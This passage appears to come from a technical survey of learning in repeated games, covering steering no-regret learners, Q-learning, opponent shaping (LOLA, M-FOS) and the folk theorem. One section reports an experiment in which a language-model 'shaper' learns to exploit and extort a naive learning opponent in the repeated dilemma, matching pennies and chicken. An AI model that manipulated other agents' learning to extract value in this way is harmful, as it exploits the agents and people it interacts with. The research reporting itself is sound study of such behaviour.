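This arrangement requires each player to see the other's payoffs as well as its moves. Bajaj and colleagues prove that if players see only moves, there are games in which no algorithm keeps the ratio below any fixed number. The test also counts every departure from the prescribed algorithm as a violation, so an agent using a different but harmless learning rule would be punished permanently, just like one trying to lead.

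The underlying idea is older. In *Efficient Learning Equilibrium* (2002), Brafman and Tennenholtz argued that the learning algorithms themselves should be in equilibrium, even though the players do not know at the start which game they are playing. They also required that, within a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, deviating stops being profitable and players who comply earn about what they would in a Nash equilibrium of the known game. They proved that such algorithms exist if players can observe each other fully. Without full observation, such algorithms don't always exist, though they do when the players' interests coincide. A 2004 journal article of the same name adds a version that aims for the largest total payoff for the players instead of a Nash equilibrium.

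In an equilibrium of this kind, the designer chooses the learning algorithms so that following them is a best response, and part of each algorithm exists only to make deviation unprofitable. Kalai and Lehrer's players, by contrast, learn in order to predict each other.

### When the learner's payoffs are unknown

A leader has to know what the learner wants, or find out. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, proved that this can be impossible if the leader knows only that the other player has no regret. Their proof uses two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. With 0.1 for a small number in their example, the payoffs are:

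| Moves | Leader | Learner in game 1 | Learner in game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, Left | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Top, Right | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Bottom, Left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom, Right | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

In game 1, Right is always better for the learner, so the leader's best option is to play Bottom and earn 0.1. In game 2, the learner prefers Left against Top and Right against Bottom. If the leader plays Top slightly more than half the time, the learner plays Left and the leader earns nearly 0.5.

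Suppose the learner plays Right in both games. A leader who wants its 0.1 a round in game 1 must play Bottom almost always. The leader sees the same moves from the learner in game 2, so it plays Bottom there too and gets 0.1 instead of 0.5. The learner has almost no regret, because Right is the best reply to Bottom.

The leader could test the learner by playing Top for a long time, since a no-regret learner in game 2 would eventually have to switch to Left. But in game 1, the leader loses 0.1 in each such round. The learner can delay switching until the leader's losses from testing would be too large if this were game 1, and still have no regret. Zhang and colleagues design this learner to fit the leader's particular algorithm. They therefore rule out a method that works against every no-regret learner, though one may still work against the algorithms people commonly use.

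In at least two cases, a leader that doesn't know the learner's payoffs can learn enough about them to steer it. In the first, the learner has two actions and always shifts towards the one that would have had the higher payoff in the last round, so each shift shows which action it prefers against the leader's current mixture. If the leader also has two actions, it can repeatedly halve the range of possible mixtures to find the one that makes the learner indifferent, and 20 tests narrow the range to about a millionth. In the second case, the leader knows the exact formula that the learner uses to update its probabilities and can work backwards from the updates to the payoffs. In both cases, the leader then commits to a slightly cautious version of its Stackelberg strategy to allow for small errors in its estimates.

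Even when finding out is possible, it may take too long. Suppose the rival in the output game best-responds to the average of all the leader's past outputs, and the leader has produced 4 for 100 rounds. If the leader moves to 6, it will take 200 rounds before it earns 16 a round again. A test that lasts twice as long as everything before it triples the length of the history, so ten in a row would multiply it by about 59,000. Brown and colleagues prove that this difficulty can be unavoidable by constructing games in which the number of rounds a leader needs to learn its Stackelberg strategy grows polynomially with its number of actions if the opponent is a no-swap-regret learner, but exponentially if the opponent uses a certain mean-based algorithm.

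*Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that with a sufficiently accurate simulator of the learner, a polynomial number of interactions is enough in a large set of games. But a leader that can't tell whether a prediction of the learner's payoffs is accurate generally can't guarantee both nearly the Stackelberg value when the prediction is good and no regret when it is bad.

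### When computing the best plan is too hard

A leader who knows both players' payoffs and the learner's exact algorithm could in principle simulate every sequence of moves and choose the best, but with two actions and 100 rounds there are 2¹⁰⁰ sequences, too many to simulate. Researchers have found fast methods for some special cases. For example, a seller who faces a buyer using a mean-based algorithm can work out how to extract nearly all of the buyer's value.

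Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) proved in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* that, unless P = NP, no fast general method can find the best sequence of actions against a learner that uses multiplicative weights. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. On some games, any efficient algorithm falls short of the best sequence by at least a fixed amount per round. An earlier result covered only fictitious play, which isn't a no-regret algorithm, and showed only a fixed loss over the whole game.

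Their proof turns a version of the travelling-salesman problem into a game. In this version, all distances between cities are 1 or 2, and even finding a tour within about 0.19% of the shortest is too hard in general. The leader's actions represent roads between cities, and a near-optimal sequence of moves would reveal a near-optimal tour.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, extended the result to a broad class of mean-based learners. It holds even if the leader can randomise in every round and only has to compete with the best sequence that doesn't randomise. They start from the problem of finding a large *independent set*, a group of points in a network with no direct connections between them.

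In this game, the learner has a rewarding action for each point. The leader earns 1 each time it "harvests" a point while the learner is playing that point's rewarding action. Suppose the leader first lowers the total of every rewarding action to −100. It can then "activate" one point for 150 rounds, which raises the total of that point's rewarding action to 50 and makes that action the learner's favourite. Each round of harvesting lowers the total by 1, so the leader earns about 50 before it has to move on to another point.

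The learner also has an "alarm" action for each connection. If the leader has activated only one of the two connected points, the alarm's total is 0, which does no harm. If the leader has activated both, the total is 150 and the learner plays the alarm instead of the rewarding action. The leader can therefore gain only from points that aren't connected to each other, so planning well requires finding a large set of such points, called an independent set.

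These results concern the hardest cases. The games are artificial and grow with the number of rounds. The construction also depends on exact payoffs, and Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open whether small random changes would make the problem easier. The results still allow a leader to earn the Stackelberg value, which is easy to compute when it knows the payoffs, but they limit its ability to find the best plan when changing its play over time would earn more.

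In zero-sum games, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that a leader gains little by planning ahead. If the leader can calculate the learner's current probabilities, it can choose the best single action against them in each round. This always earns at least the equilibrium payoff, and the learner's regret guarantee limits how much more any plan could earn. If the learner's regret is at most 1,000 over a million rounds, no plan can beat this short-sighted one by more than an average of 0.001 a round.

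## Reinforcement learners that share an environment

A leader who steers a learner has to know or discover the game and then plan ahead, but most learning programs do neither. A *reinforcement learner* tries actions, observes the rewards and gradually shifts towards the actions that have produced the highest rewards. Computer scientists designed the standard methods for a single agent in a *stationary environment*, where the rules that produce the next state and reward do not change. When several such agents share an environment, each is part of what the others are learning about.

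### What one learner sees

*Q-learning*, one of the standard methods, keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. The entry estimates the total discounted reward from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Suppose the action earns r and leads to state s′. The learner then moves the entry part of the way towards what it has just seen:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ × (highest entry for s′) − Q(s, a)]

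Here α sets how far the entry moves, and γ is the value of a reward in the next round relative to the same reward now. The entries converge to the correct values if the environment is stationary, the settings are suitable, and the learner keeps trying every action in every state.

Tit-for-tat is such an environment. Let the state be the move that tit-for-tat is about to make, which the learner knows because it is the learner's own previous move. If γ is 0.9, the correct entries for the standard dilemma are:

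| Tit-for-tat is about to | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 30 | 29.3 |
| Defect | 27 | 25.3 |

A Q-learner that explores for long enough will find these numbers and cooperate, without ever knowing that its opponent is tit-for-tat.

Now replace tit-for-tat with any other agent, which takes action b in state s with probability π(b | s). The game itself specifies a reward R(s, a, b) for the first agent and a probability T(s′ | s, a, b) of moving to state s′. The first agent chooses only a, so the rewards and transitions it experiences are averages over the other agent's policy:

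Average reward for a in s = Σ_b π(b | s) R(s, a, b)

Chance of moving from s to s′ after a = Σ_b π(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b)

With more than two agents, b stands for everything the others do. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) puts the same averages inside the formula for the value of a state. R and T are fixed, so the averages change only when π does. If π is fixed too, the other agent is only a source of randomness, and single-agent methods are enough. If the other agent learns, π changes and so do the averages.

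In a stag hunt, suppose a learner's partner hunts stag 80% of the time. Hunting stag then earns the learner 1.6 on average, and hunting hare earns 1. If the partner's rate falls to 30%, hunting stag earns 0.6 on average. A learner that has hunted stag for 1,000 rounds, and averages all its past rewards for stag, will need another 1,500 rounds before its estimate falls to 1, and the partner may have changed again by then.

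Giving more weight to recent rewards shortens the delay. That would be enough for the cliff above the rocky bridge, which erodes at the same pace whatever the traveller does. But the partner may have stopped hunting stag because of what the learner did. If the learner keeps experimenting with hare, the partner finds stag unreliable and hunts it less, which makes stag unreliable for the learner too. Each agent's estimates may be accurate at every moment without predicting what would happen if it changed its own policy. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues classify algorithms by how they deal with this problem. The simplest ignore changes in the other agents. Others discard old data, prepare for opponents of an assumed type, or learn a model of the opponent. The most sophisticated allow for an opponent that is modelling them.

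Having many agents helps a little, as von Neumann and Morgenstern hoped. In *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018) borrowed a technique from statistical physics so that each agent tracks its neighbours' average action instead of each neighbour separately. This makes the table much smaller, but the average still changes while everyone learns. Their proof that the agents converge to a Nash equilibrium assumes that every game that arises during learning has an equilibrium that is either the best possible outcome for every player or one in which no player loses if the others depart from it. The game between two drivers at a narrow bridge has no such equilibrium, because a driver who presses on while the other yields would lose everything if the other pressed on too. Yang and colleagues report that their algorithm seems not to need the assumption in practice.

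### Q-learners in the repeated dilemma

In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) ran some of the first experiments on this problem. Earlier research had mostly studied single agents, teams with identical rewards, and zero-sum games, whereas the players' interests in the repeated dilemma coincide only partly. Sandholm and Crites had Q-learners play against tit-for-tat and each other. They varied how many past rounds a learner could see, how long it explored, and whether it stored its estimates in a table or in a recurrent neural network, which can in principle remember events from any number of rounds back.

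Every learner came to play optimally against tit-for-tat. Against another Q-learner, all of them had difficulty and none performed consistently. The ones that did best had access to more past rounds, used lookup tables and explored for longer. According to Sandholm and Crites, the learners had difficulty because the other learner's adaptation made the environment non-stationary and because neither learner started with a policy designed to encourage cooperation.

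A success in the same research project helps to separate these two causes. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Adaptive Neural Networks* (Barto, 1996) reports that Crites also trained a separate controller for each of four elevators in a simulated ten-floor building, all with the same goal of reducing passengers' waiting times. After about 60,000 hours of simulated operation, the average squared waiting time was 296 with the learned controllers, compared with 338 for the best existing method the researchers could find. These controllers were also learning at the same time and changing one another's environment, so non-stationarity alone does not always prevent good results, but it does more damage when an agent can gain at another's expense.

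### Learning a best response

In *Rational and Convergent Learning in Stochastic Games*, Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso proposed two criteria for judging such learners. A learner is *rational* if it converges to a best response whenever the other agents' policies settle, and *convergent* if its own policy also settles. If all the agents in a game are rational in this sense and their policies settle, those policies form a Nash equilibrium.

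Bowling and Veloso (2002), in *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate*, found that none of the existing algorithms they examined met both conditions. In matching pennies, for example, two learners that each move steadily towards their current best response can cycle without converging. Their method, "Win or Learn Fast", varies the size of the learning steps. An agent learns quickly when it is doing worse than expected and slowly when it is doing better, so that the other agent has time to adapt. They proved that two such learners converge in a restricted class of repeated games, and their experiments covered a wider range.

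The standard does not specify which policies the learners should settle on. In the repeated dilemma, two learners meet it if they settle on constant defection, and also if they settle on tit-for-tat with a long enough future ahead of them. In the stag hunt, two learners meet it if both hunt hare. The definition treats the others' final policies as given, although a learner's earlier behaviour may help determine them. It therefore requires an agent to solve a parametric problem once one exists, but does not specify which parametric problem the agent should try to end up with.

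### When learning rules compete

Two learners that each pursue their own payoff often end up in a bad equilibrium. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) measured how often this happens in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where a player who cooperates gives up 1 so that the other gets 2. Mutual cooperation earns each player 1 per round, and mutual defection earns 0. Each player's policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

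A *selfish learner* in this model repeatedly considers a small change to its policy and adopts the change if the new policy would earn more against the other player's current policy. McAvoy and colleagues started pairs of selfish learners from random policies and let them learn until neither had adopted a change for 10,000 steps. Of 100,000 such runs, about 6% ended in mutual cooperation and the vast majority in mutual defection.

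They then replaced one of the two learners with one that follows a different rule. The new learner mostly accepts changes that raise the players' total payoff when their payoffs are nearly equal, and changes that narrow the gap when their payoffs are far apart. Most runs now ended in cooperation, even though the other player was still selfish. When both players start by defecting, for example, their payoffs are equal but low, so the new learner begins to cooperate occasionally. This lowers its own payoff at first. But it avoids large inequality by making its cooperation depend on the other player's, and once that dependence is strong enough, cooperation becomes the selfish learner's best response.

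Both halves of the rule are necessary. A learner that optimized only the total payoff ended up cooperating unconditionally while its selfish partner defected, and one that optimized only equality accepted equally low payoffs for both.

McAvoy and colleagues next let the learning rules evolve, so that a rule became more common if it had a higher average payoff. The outcome depended on how long the players could learn before their payoffs counted. With fewer than about 20 learning steps, selfish learning won. With somewhat more, whichever rule started out common enough won. Beyond about 60 steps, the fair and efficient rule took over, even if only one player in a thousand used it at first. When that rule is rare, its users mostly meet selfish learners and teach them to cooperate, while selfish learners mostly meet each other and defect. A selfish learner does as well as its partner in a mixed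 pair, but few selfish learners are in one, so their average payoff is lower.

Selfish learning was not displaced in games where two selfish learners already reach the highest total payoff, even if they divide it unequally. The simulated populations contained only two learning rules, so the result shows that selfish learning can be displaced, but not that its replacement would survive competition from every other rule. A learner using the replacement must also know both players' payoffs.

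In these simulations, players who tried to increase only their own payoff at each step earned less than players who aimed at something else. The selfish learners evaluated every change as if the other player's policy would stay the same, so they may have done worse because of this mistaken assumption rather than because they didn't care about others.

### Putting the other agent's learning into the objective

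An agent that uses *opponent shaping* still pursues only its own reward, but corrects its model to include its own effect on how the other agents learn. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea with a method called LOLA.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine the two agents' policies, such as their probabilities of cooperating, and let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) and V₂(θ₁, θ₂) be their expected returns. A *naive learner* holds θ₂ fixed and takes a small step in the direction that raises its own return fastest. With a step size of δ:

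Change in θ₁ = δ ∂V₁/∂θ₁

A LOLA learner tries to increase the return it will have after the other agent has taken one learning step. This is V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where LOLA assumes that the other agent is naive and has a step size of η:

Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂

For a small step, the new objective is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ × ∂V₁/∂θ₂

The first agent can affect the last product in two ways, since both of its factors depend on θ₁. Foerster and colleagues kept only the effect on Δθ₂, the other agent's learning step, because that was the effect they wanted to study. The LOLA rule is then

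Change in θ₁ = δ ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη (∂V₁/∂θ₂)(∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

The first term is the naive one. In the extra term, ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much the first agent would gain from a shift in the other's policy, and the second derivative measures how a change in the first agent's policy would alter the direction of the other's update. Their product therefore favours changes that lead the other agent to learn behaviour that benefits the first.

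A small version of the repeated dilemma shows the effect. Suppose the shaper cooperates with probability p if its partner cooperated in the previous round and with probability r if the partner defected. The partner cooperates with probability y in every round. All three probabilities start at 0.5, both agents care about their long-run average payoff, and η is 0.1. Leaving out the common factor δ, the two terms are:

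| Shaper's probability of cooperating | Naive term | Extra term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the partner cooperated (p) | −0.75 | +1.05 | +0.30 |
| After the partner defected (r) | −0.75 | −1.40 | −2.15 |

A naive learner would lower both probabilities, p and r, equally and drift towards constant defection. The shaper raises p slightly and cuts r sharply, which is a step towards tit-for-tat. At the start, the partner would gain by cooperating less. If the shaper reaches p = 0.8 and r = 0.2 while the partner is still at 0.5, the partner gains by cooperating more, and a naive partner will do so. The shaper reciprocates because its reward depends on what its partner learns, not because it aims to be fair or to help.

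### Results with LOLA

Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of agents in the repeated dilemma with nonstandard payoffs. After adding 3 to each payoff so that none is negative, mutual cooperation earns each agent 2 a round, mutual defection 1, a lone defector 3 and a lone cooperator 0. In 50 training runs, naive pairs averaged 1.02 a round and LOLA pairs 1.94. The LOLA agents' policies matched tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with about 21% for naive learners. When the agents had to estimate the derivatives from sampled games, as they would in most realistic problems, LOLA pairs still averaged 1.83. In matching pennies, LOLA agents nearly always learned to toss fair coins, while naive learners developed predictable habits that their opponents could exploit.

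The researchers also tested a more complicated game in which a red and a blue agent move around a grid collecting coins. An agent gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. If both take every coin they can reach, they average zero. Naive learners did this, whereas about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were of their own colour. These LOLA agents could read each other's policy parameters directly, which real competitors would rarely allow. When they had to infer the parameters from behaviour, the share fell to about 60%.

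*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), a later refinement, concludes that self-interested agents with the right learning rule can learn policies with socially optimal outcomes in the repeated dilemma. Selfish learning therefore need not end in mutual defection, which is consistent with McAvoy and colleagues' result because theirs concerns naive selfish learners.

### Two agents that both shape

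LOLA assumes that its opponent is naive. If both agents use LOLA, both are wrong about each other. An agent could try to correct this by assuming that its opponent uses LOLA, and the opponent could respond by assuming that, and so on. Foerster and colleagues tested one further level, which they call second-order LOLA. With 3 added to each payoff as before, the average earnings per round were:

| | Against a naive learner | Against LOLA | Against second-order LOLA |
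|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner earns | 1.01 | 1.46 | 1.54 |
| LOLA earns | 1.72 | 1.96 | 1.86 |

Switching from naive learning to LOLA increases an agent's reward against all three opponents. Going one level further does not help, since a second-order agent earns 1.83 against LOLA, while a LOLA agent earns 1.96. Foerster and colleagues took this as a sign that two LOLA agents may be in equilibrium among learning rules of this type. They did not prove it, and they expected that an adversary using a broader search might be able to exploit LOLA.

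The mistaken assumption does little harm here because the policy that teaches a naive learner to cooperate, tit-for-tat, also works well against itself. The output game has no such luck. If a firm produces x and its rival y, the naive term is 12 − 2x − y. The firm loses x for each unit that the rival adds, and each unit that the firm adds makes the rival want to produce less, so LOLA's extra term is ηx. With η at 0.5, one learning step takes a naive rival exactly to its best response, and the firms settle as follows:

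| Learning rules | Outputs | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| Both naive | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 |
| LOLA and naive | 6 and 3 | 18 and 9 |
| Both LOLA | 4.8 and 4.8 | 11.52 and 11.52 |

Against a naive rival, a firm using LOLA reaches the Stackelberg outcome without any announcement or explicit plan. Each firm earns more with LOLA whichever rule its rival uses, but when both use it, both earn less than if they had stayed naive, so the choice between learning rules is a prisoner's dilemma. Two LOLA firms each produce 4.8, and each predicts that the other is about to cut its output to 3.6, but neither ever does. If LOLA also kept the part of the derivative that Foerster and colleagues left out, both firms would produce 6 and earn nothing.

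*COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" because LOLA agents assume that they can shape others without having to adapt to being shaped. It also notes that LOLA can push agents away from a stable outcome they have already reached. In the output game, two naive firms at the equilibrium of 4 each would have no reason to move, but the extra term leads both to increase output. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces the failure to the same cause, with both agents accelerating because each expects the other to give way.

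The two papers offer different repairs. *COLA* (consistent learning with opponent-learning awareness) tries to make each agent's assumption about how the other learns match how the other actually learns. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* restores the omitted part of the derivative and, as *LOQA* (2024) explains, blends LOLA with a more cautious rule called *look ahead*. A look-ahead agent predicts the other's next step but does not try to influence it, and the rule has strong convergence guarantees. The blend gains stability by shaping less when shaping would make learning unstable.

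### Learning to shape by trial and error

LOLA also looks only one learning step ahead, needs the opponent's learning rule, and relies on second derivatives that are very noisy when an agent has to estimate them. Chris Lu and colleagues avoided these problems in 2022 with *model-free opponent shaping*, or M-FOS. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) describes M-FOS as treating the opponent's whole learning process as one long game. An inner agent plays the ordinary game for many episodes, and the opponent updates its policy after each one. An outer agent chooses the inner agent's policy for each episode and tries to maximise the total reward over all of them. The outer agent can accept lower rewards in early episodes if they lead the opponent to learn behaviour that increases its reward in later ones.

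M-FOS treats shaping as ordinary reinforcement learning. The opponent's learning rule is fixed, so over the long game it is part of the environment. The outer agent can discover the rule's effects by trial and error, without a formula for it. M-FOS outperformed LOLA agents in the repeated dilemma. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced M-FOS's two agents with a single recurrent neural network, called SHAPER, whose memory carries over from one episode to the next.

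Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted this approach to language models, which have no such internal memory. Their method, ShapeLLM, supplies the memory as text in the shaper's input before each move, giving the latest moves and a running count of how often each combination of moves has occurred. The naive learner's input contains only the game's description and the latest moves. The naive learner updates after every episode of 20 rounds, while the shaper updates after five episodes, so that its update reflects the effects of several of its opponent's updates. Both are copies of Gemma 2, a small open model from Google with about 2 billion parameters, and each chooses its move by producing a single word or letter.

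The researchers trained pairs on several games and then had each trained pair play 100 more games. In *chicken*, both players do badly if neither swerves, and a player who goes straight while the other swerves does best. The table gives the average payoffs per round:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
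| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the stag hunt, nine out of ten pairs of naive learners settled on hare, while every pair with a shaper settled on stag. Although the shaper was trained only to maximize its own reward, it solved the coordination problem for both players. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies it took nearly all the reward, and in chicken it earned about three times as much as its opponent. A naive learner given a summary of all the moves so far in the current episode did not produce these effects. The shaper succeeded whether its opponent initially tended to cooperate or to defect.

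### Extortion

These results show that shaping does not reliably make selfish agents cooperate. The extra term in LOLA rewards any influence that raises the shaper's return. In the repeated dilemma, the most profitable influence may be reciprocity against another shaper, but it can be exploitation against a naive learner. In the language-model experiment, the shaper cooperated often at first, then much less. It held that lower rate for a time to keep its opponent cooperating, then reduced it further.

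Garcia Segura and colleagues achieved mutual cooperation in the dilemma only after changing the shaper's reward to be highest for mutual cooperation. The shaper then received 5.88 a round on this altered scale, and its opponent, whose payoffs were unchanged, received 2.86. Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs would not have been enough, because at equilibrium the shaper would then have cooperated while the opponent defected.

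The opponents in these experiments were unusually easy to exploit. A player can guarantee at least 1 per round in the dilemma by always defecting, and an average of zero in matching pennies by tossing a fair coin. The naive learners earned far less in both games. A no-regret learner would have earned at least about these guaranteed amounts in the long run, whatever the shaper did, but the method that trained the language models has no such guarantee. Garcia Segura and colleagues also tested only one small model, in games with two actions and no conversation, and matched each shaper with a naive learner. Their results show that one language model can exploit another's training in this way, but not how well larger models would resist.

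An agent can also resist extortion by refusing to maximise its own payoff. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people played the repeated dilemma against a computer program without knowing it was one. Some faced a generous program and others an extortionate one, which let them gain by cooperating but kept most of the benefit. A participant could earn the most against either program by cooperating in every round.

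People cooperated about 31% of the time in the first three rounds. By the last three, cooperation had risen to 85% among those who faced the generous program but was still only 33% among those who faced the extortionate one. When participants knew beforehand they were playing a computer, the difference disappeared. Those who refused to cooperate with the extortionate program gave up money but also made extortion less profitable, since an extortioner gains only when the other player cooperates.

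## Repetition, commitment and the choice of disposition

People have less reason to try to extort someone they expect to refuse. An agent's results can depend on what kind of agent others think it is, as well as on its actions. Others may expect it to punish them, see that it has committed itself to a course of action, or recognise its character. A self-interested agent then has a reason to become the kind of agent that others treat well, even if that kind sometimes acts against its own interest.

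### How punishment supports cooperation

Suppose two grudgers, who each answer a single defection by defecting forever, play the standard dilemma. Let δ be the weight of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now, so that a payoff two rounds away has weight δ². A player who faces a grudger can compare two plans:

Cooperate throughout: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

Defect from now on: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

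Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ shows that cooperation is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which means δ ≥ 0.5. A defector gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round. When δ is 0.5, all the later rounds together count exactly as much as the present one.

δ can also stand for the probability that there will be another round, which writers on the dilemma call the "shadow of the future". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* explains, it makes little mathematical difference which meaning δ has. Two grudgers can therefore cooperate even if they expect, on average, only one more round after this one.

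A grudger's threat of permanent punishment is rational to carry out, because once the punishment has begun, each player expects the other to defect forever, and defecting is the best response to that. Tit-for-tat's punishment is milder but less reliable. It deters defection only if δ is at least 2/3, and the victim may prefer not to punish. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects once, they take turns defecting from then on, and the victim earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Forgiving the defection would earn her 3 in every round, which is better when δ is above 2/3.

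Game theorists call a set of policies *subgame-perfect* if the policies are best responses to one another from every point the game could reach, including those it never does. In the dilemma, two grudgers meet this standard whenever δ is at least 0.5, but two tit-for-tat players don't meet it at any value of δ.

### The folk theorem

Patient players can sustain many other patterns in the same way. According to the *folk theorem*, which game theorists knew before anyone published it, any pattern of play that gives every player more on average than they can secure for themselves is an equilibrium outcome if the players are patient enough. In the standard dilemma, a player can always secure 1 a round by defecting, so a pattern must give each player more than that on average. Each player follows the pattern because the others would punish them for departing from it.

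Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a version of the folk theorem in which it is also rational to carry out the punishments. With three or more players, they needed an extra condition on the payoffs, roughly that the others can reward or punish each player separately. They also allowed punishers to randomise, as a punisher must in matching pennies.

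The theorem covers many outcomes that nobody would recommend. Suppose the first player in the dilemma cooperates in every round and the second cooperates in only two rounds out of five. The first averages 1.2 per round and the second 4.2. If any departure from this pattern leads both to defect forever, a patient first player accepts it, because 1.2 is more than the 1 per round from mutual defection. Constant defection by both players is also an equilibrium, however patient they are.

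In the output game, two firms can each keep producing 3 and earning 18 if each would respond to any larger output by producing 4 forever. A firm that cheats earns 20.25 once and 16 from then on, so cheating doesn't pay if δ is at least 9/17, or about 0.53. Both firms earn more than they would by each producing 4, but their customers pay a price of 6 instead of 4.

Rasmusen (1992) notes that there are many versions of the folk theorem, depending on how one defines "many", "outcome" and "equilibrium". In all of them, repetition makes cooperation possible among self-interested players, but it also allows other outcomes. A player who wants only the highest payoff should follow whichever pattern of play the others will enforce, which may be a bad one.

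### A known final round

These results depend on the players not knowing which round is the last. If they know the dilemma will last exactly 100 rounds, both defect in round 100, because neither can be punished afterwards. Nothing they do in round 99 can then affect round 100, so they defect in round 99 as well, and the same reasoning carries back to round 1. Game theorists call this *backward induction*.

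*The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) showed how implausible the conclusions of backward induction can be. A chain store has branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a different local competitor decides whether to enter the market, knowing what happened in the earlier towns. If the competitor enters, the chain can share the market or start a price war.

| What happens in a town | Chain earns | Competitor earns |
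|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 5 | 1 |
| Competitor enters, chain shares | 2 | 2 |
| Competitor enters, chain fights | 0 | 0 |

In the twentieth town, the chain has nobody left to deter, so it shares the market, and the competitor enters. A fight in the nineteenth town would therefore deter no one, so the chain shares there too. By backward induction, all 20 competitors enter and the chain earns 40. But a chain that was ready to fight in the first 17 towns would earn 91 if this kept those competitors out. Even if it had to fight ten of them before the rest stayed out, it would earn 41.

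Selten accepted the logic of the induction but doubted that anyone would act on it, and concluded that a theory of human behaviour must allow for limited rationality. *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (Rosenthal, 1981) proposed, similarly to Kadane and Larkey, that each player should put probabilities on all the later moves and solve an ordinary decision problem. A competitor should then enter if the chance of a fight is below one half. For the chain, a fight costs 2 and each competitor it deters is worth 3, so fighting pays if it deters more than two-thirds of a competitor on average.

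David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed in 1982 that a very small doubt can make fighting rational. Suppose the competitors think there is one chance in a thousand that the chain always fights, perhaps out of spite. An ordinary chain can then pass for a spiteful one by fighting. The last competitor stays out only if the chance of spite is above 1/2. For the next-to-last competitor, 1/4 is enough, because an ordinary chain would also fight some of the time to protect its reputation. The threshold halves with each earlier town, and with ten towns to go it is 1/1024, which is less than one in a thousand. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, the first eleven competitors therefore all stay out.

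A similar doubt can sustain cooperation in a repeated dilemma with a known end. If each player thinks the other might be following tit-for-tat, both may cooperate until close to the end. But such doubts also make many equilibria possible again. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that, with a suitable small doubt about the players' payoffs, a long game with a known end can have equilibria close to any outcome that gives each player more than they can secure alone.

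### Giving up options

Trockel (1986), reviewing the dispute, called the credibility of threats its crucial point. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, had treated credibility as a practical problem that a bargainer can sometimes solve by giving up freedom of choice. Suppose a buyer values a house at $20,000. The seller knows this, but would accept $16,000 rather than lose the sale. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000 the house would now cost him $22,000, so he would refuse it, and the seller can either take $16,000 or keep the house.

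The bet has changed the buyer's own incentives, so he is not bluffing and only has to show it to the seller. But the seller might find the third party and offer a small sum to cancel the bet. And if the seller has meanwhile made a similar bet against accepting less than $19,000, there is no sale, much as two firms that both try to lead in the output game make no profit.

Some threats only inform the other side of what the threatener would do anyway. Schelling was more interested in threats to do something the threatener would never want to do, such as starting a ruinous strike over a few cents an hour. To make such a threat credible, the threatener has to create a reason beforehand to carry it out, for example by staking a reputation on it. The terms must be precise, because if the threat fails, both sides will want to find a loophole.

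Promises have the same difficulty. Schelling observed that a company's "right" to be sued is valuable because it lets the company make binding promises. The second mover in the standard dilemma needs this right. If she signs a contract with a penalty of more than 2 for defecting after the first player has cooperated, defecting earns her less than the 3 she gets by cooperating. Both players then cooperate, and she never pays the penalty.

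If no court will enforce a promise, the parties may be able to divide the exchange into small steps. In Schelling's example, two donors would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did. If they give in small instalments, each risks only one instalment at a time. This turns a single dilemma into a repeated one, but the chain-store argument applies if the donors know which instalment is the last.

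### Hiring someone who wants something else

People can also commit themselves by handing the decision to someone with different incentives. An insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a motorist, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

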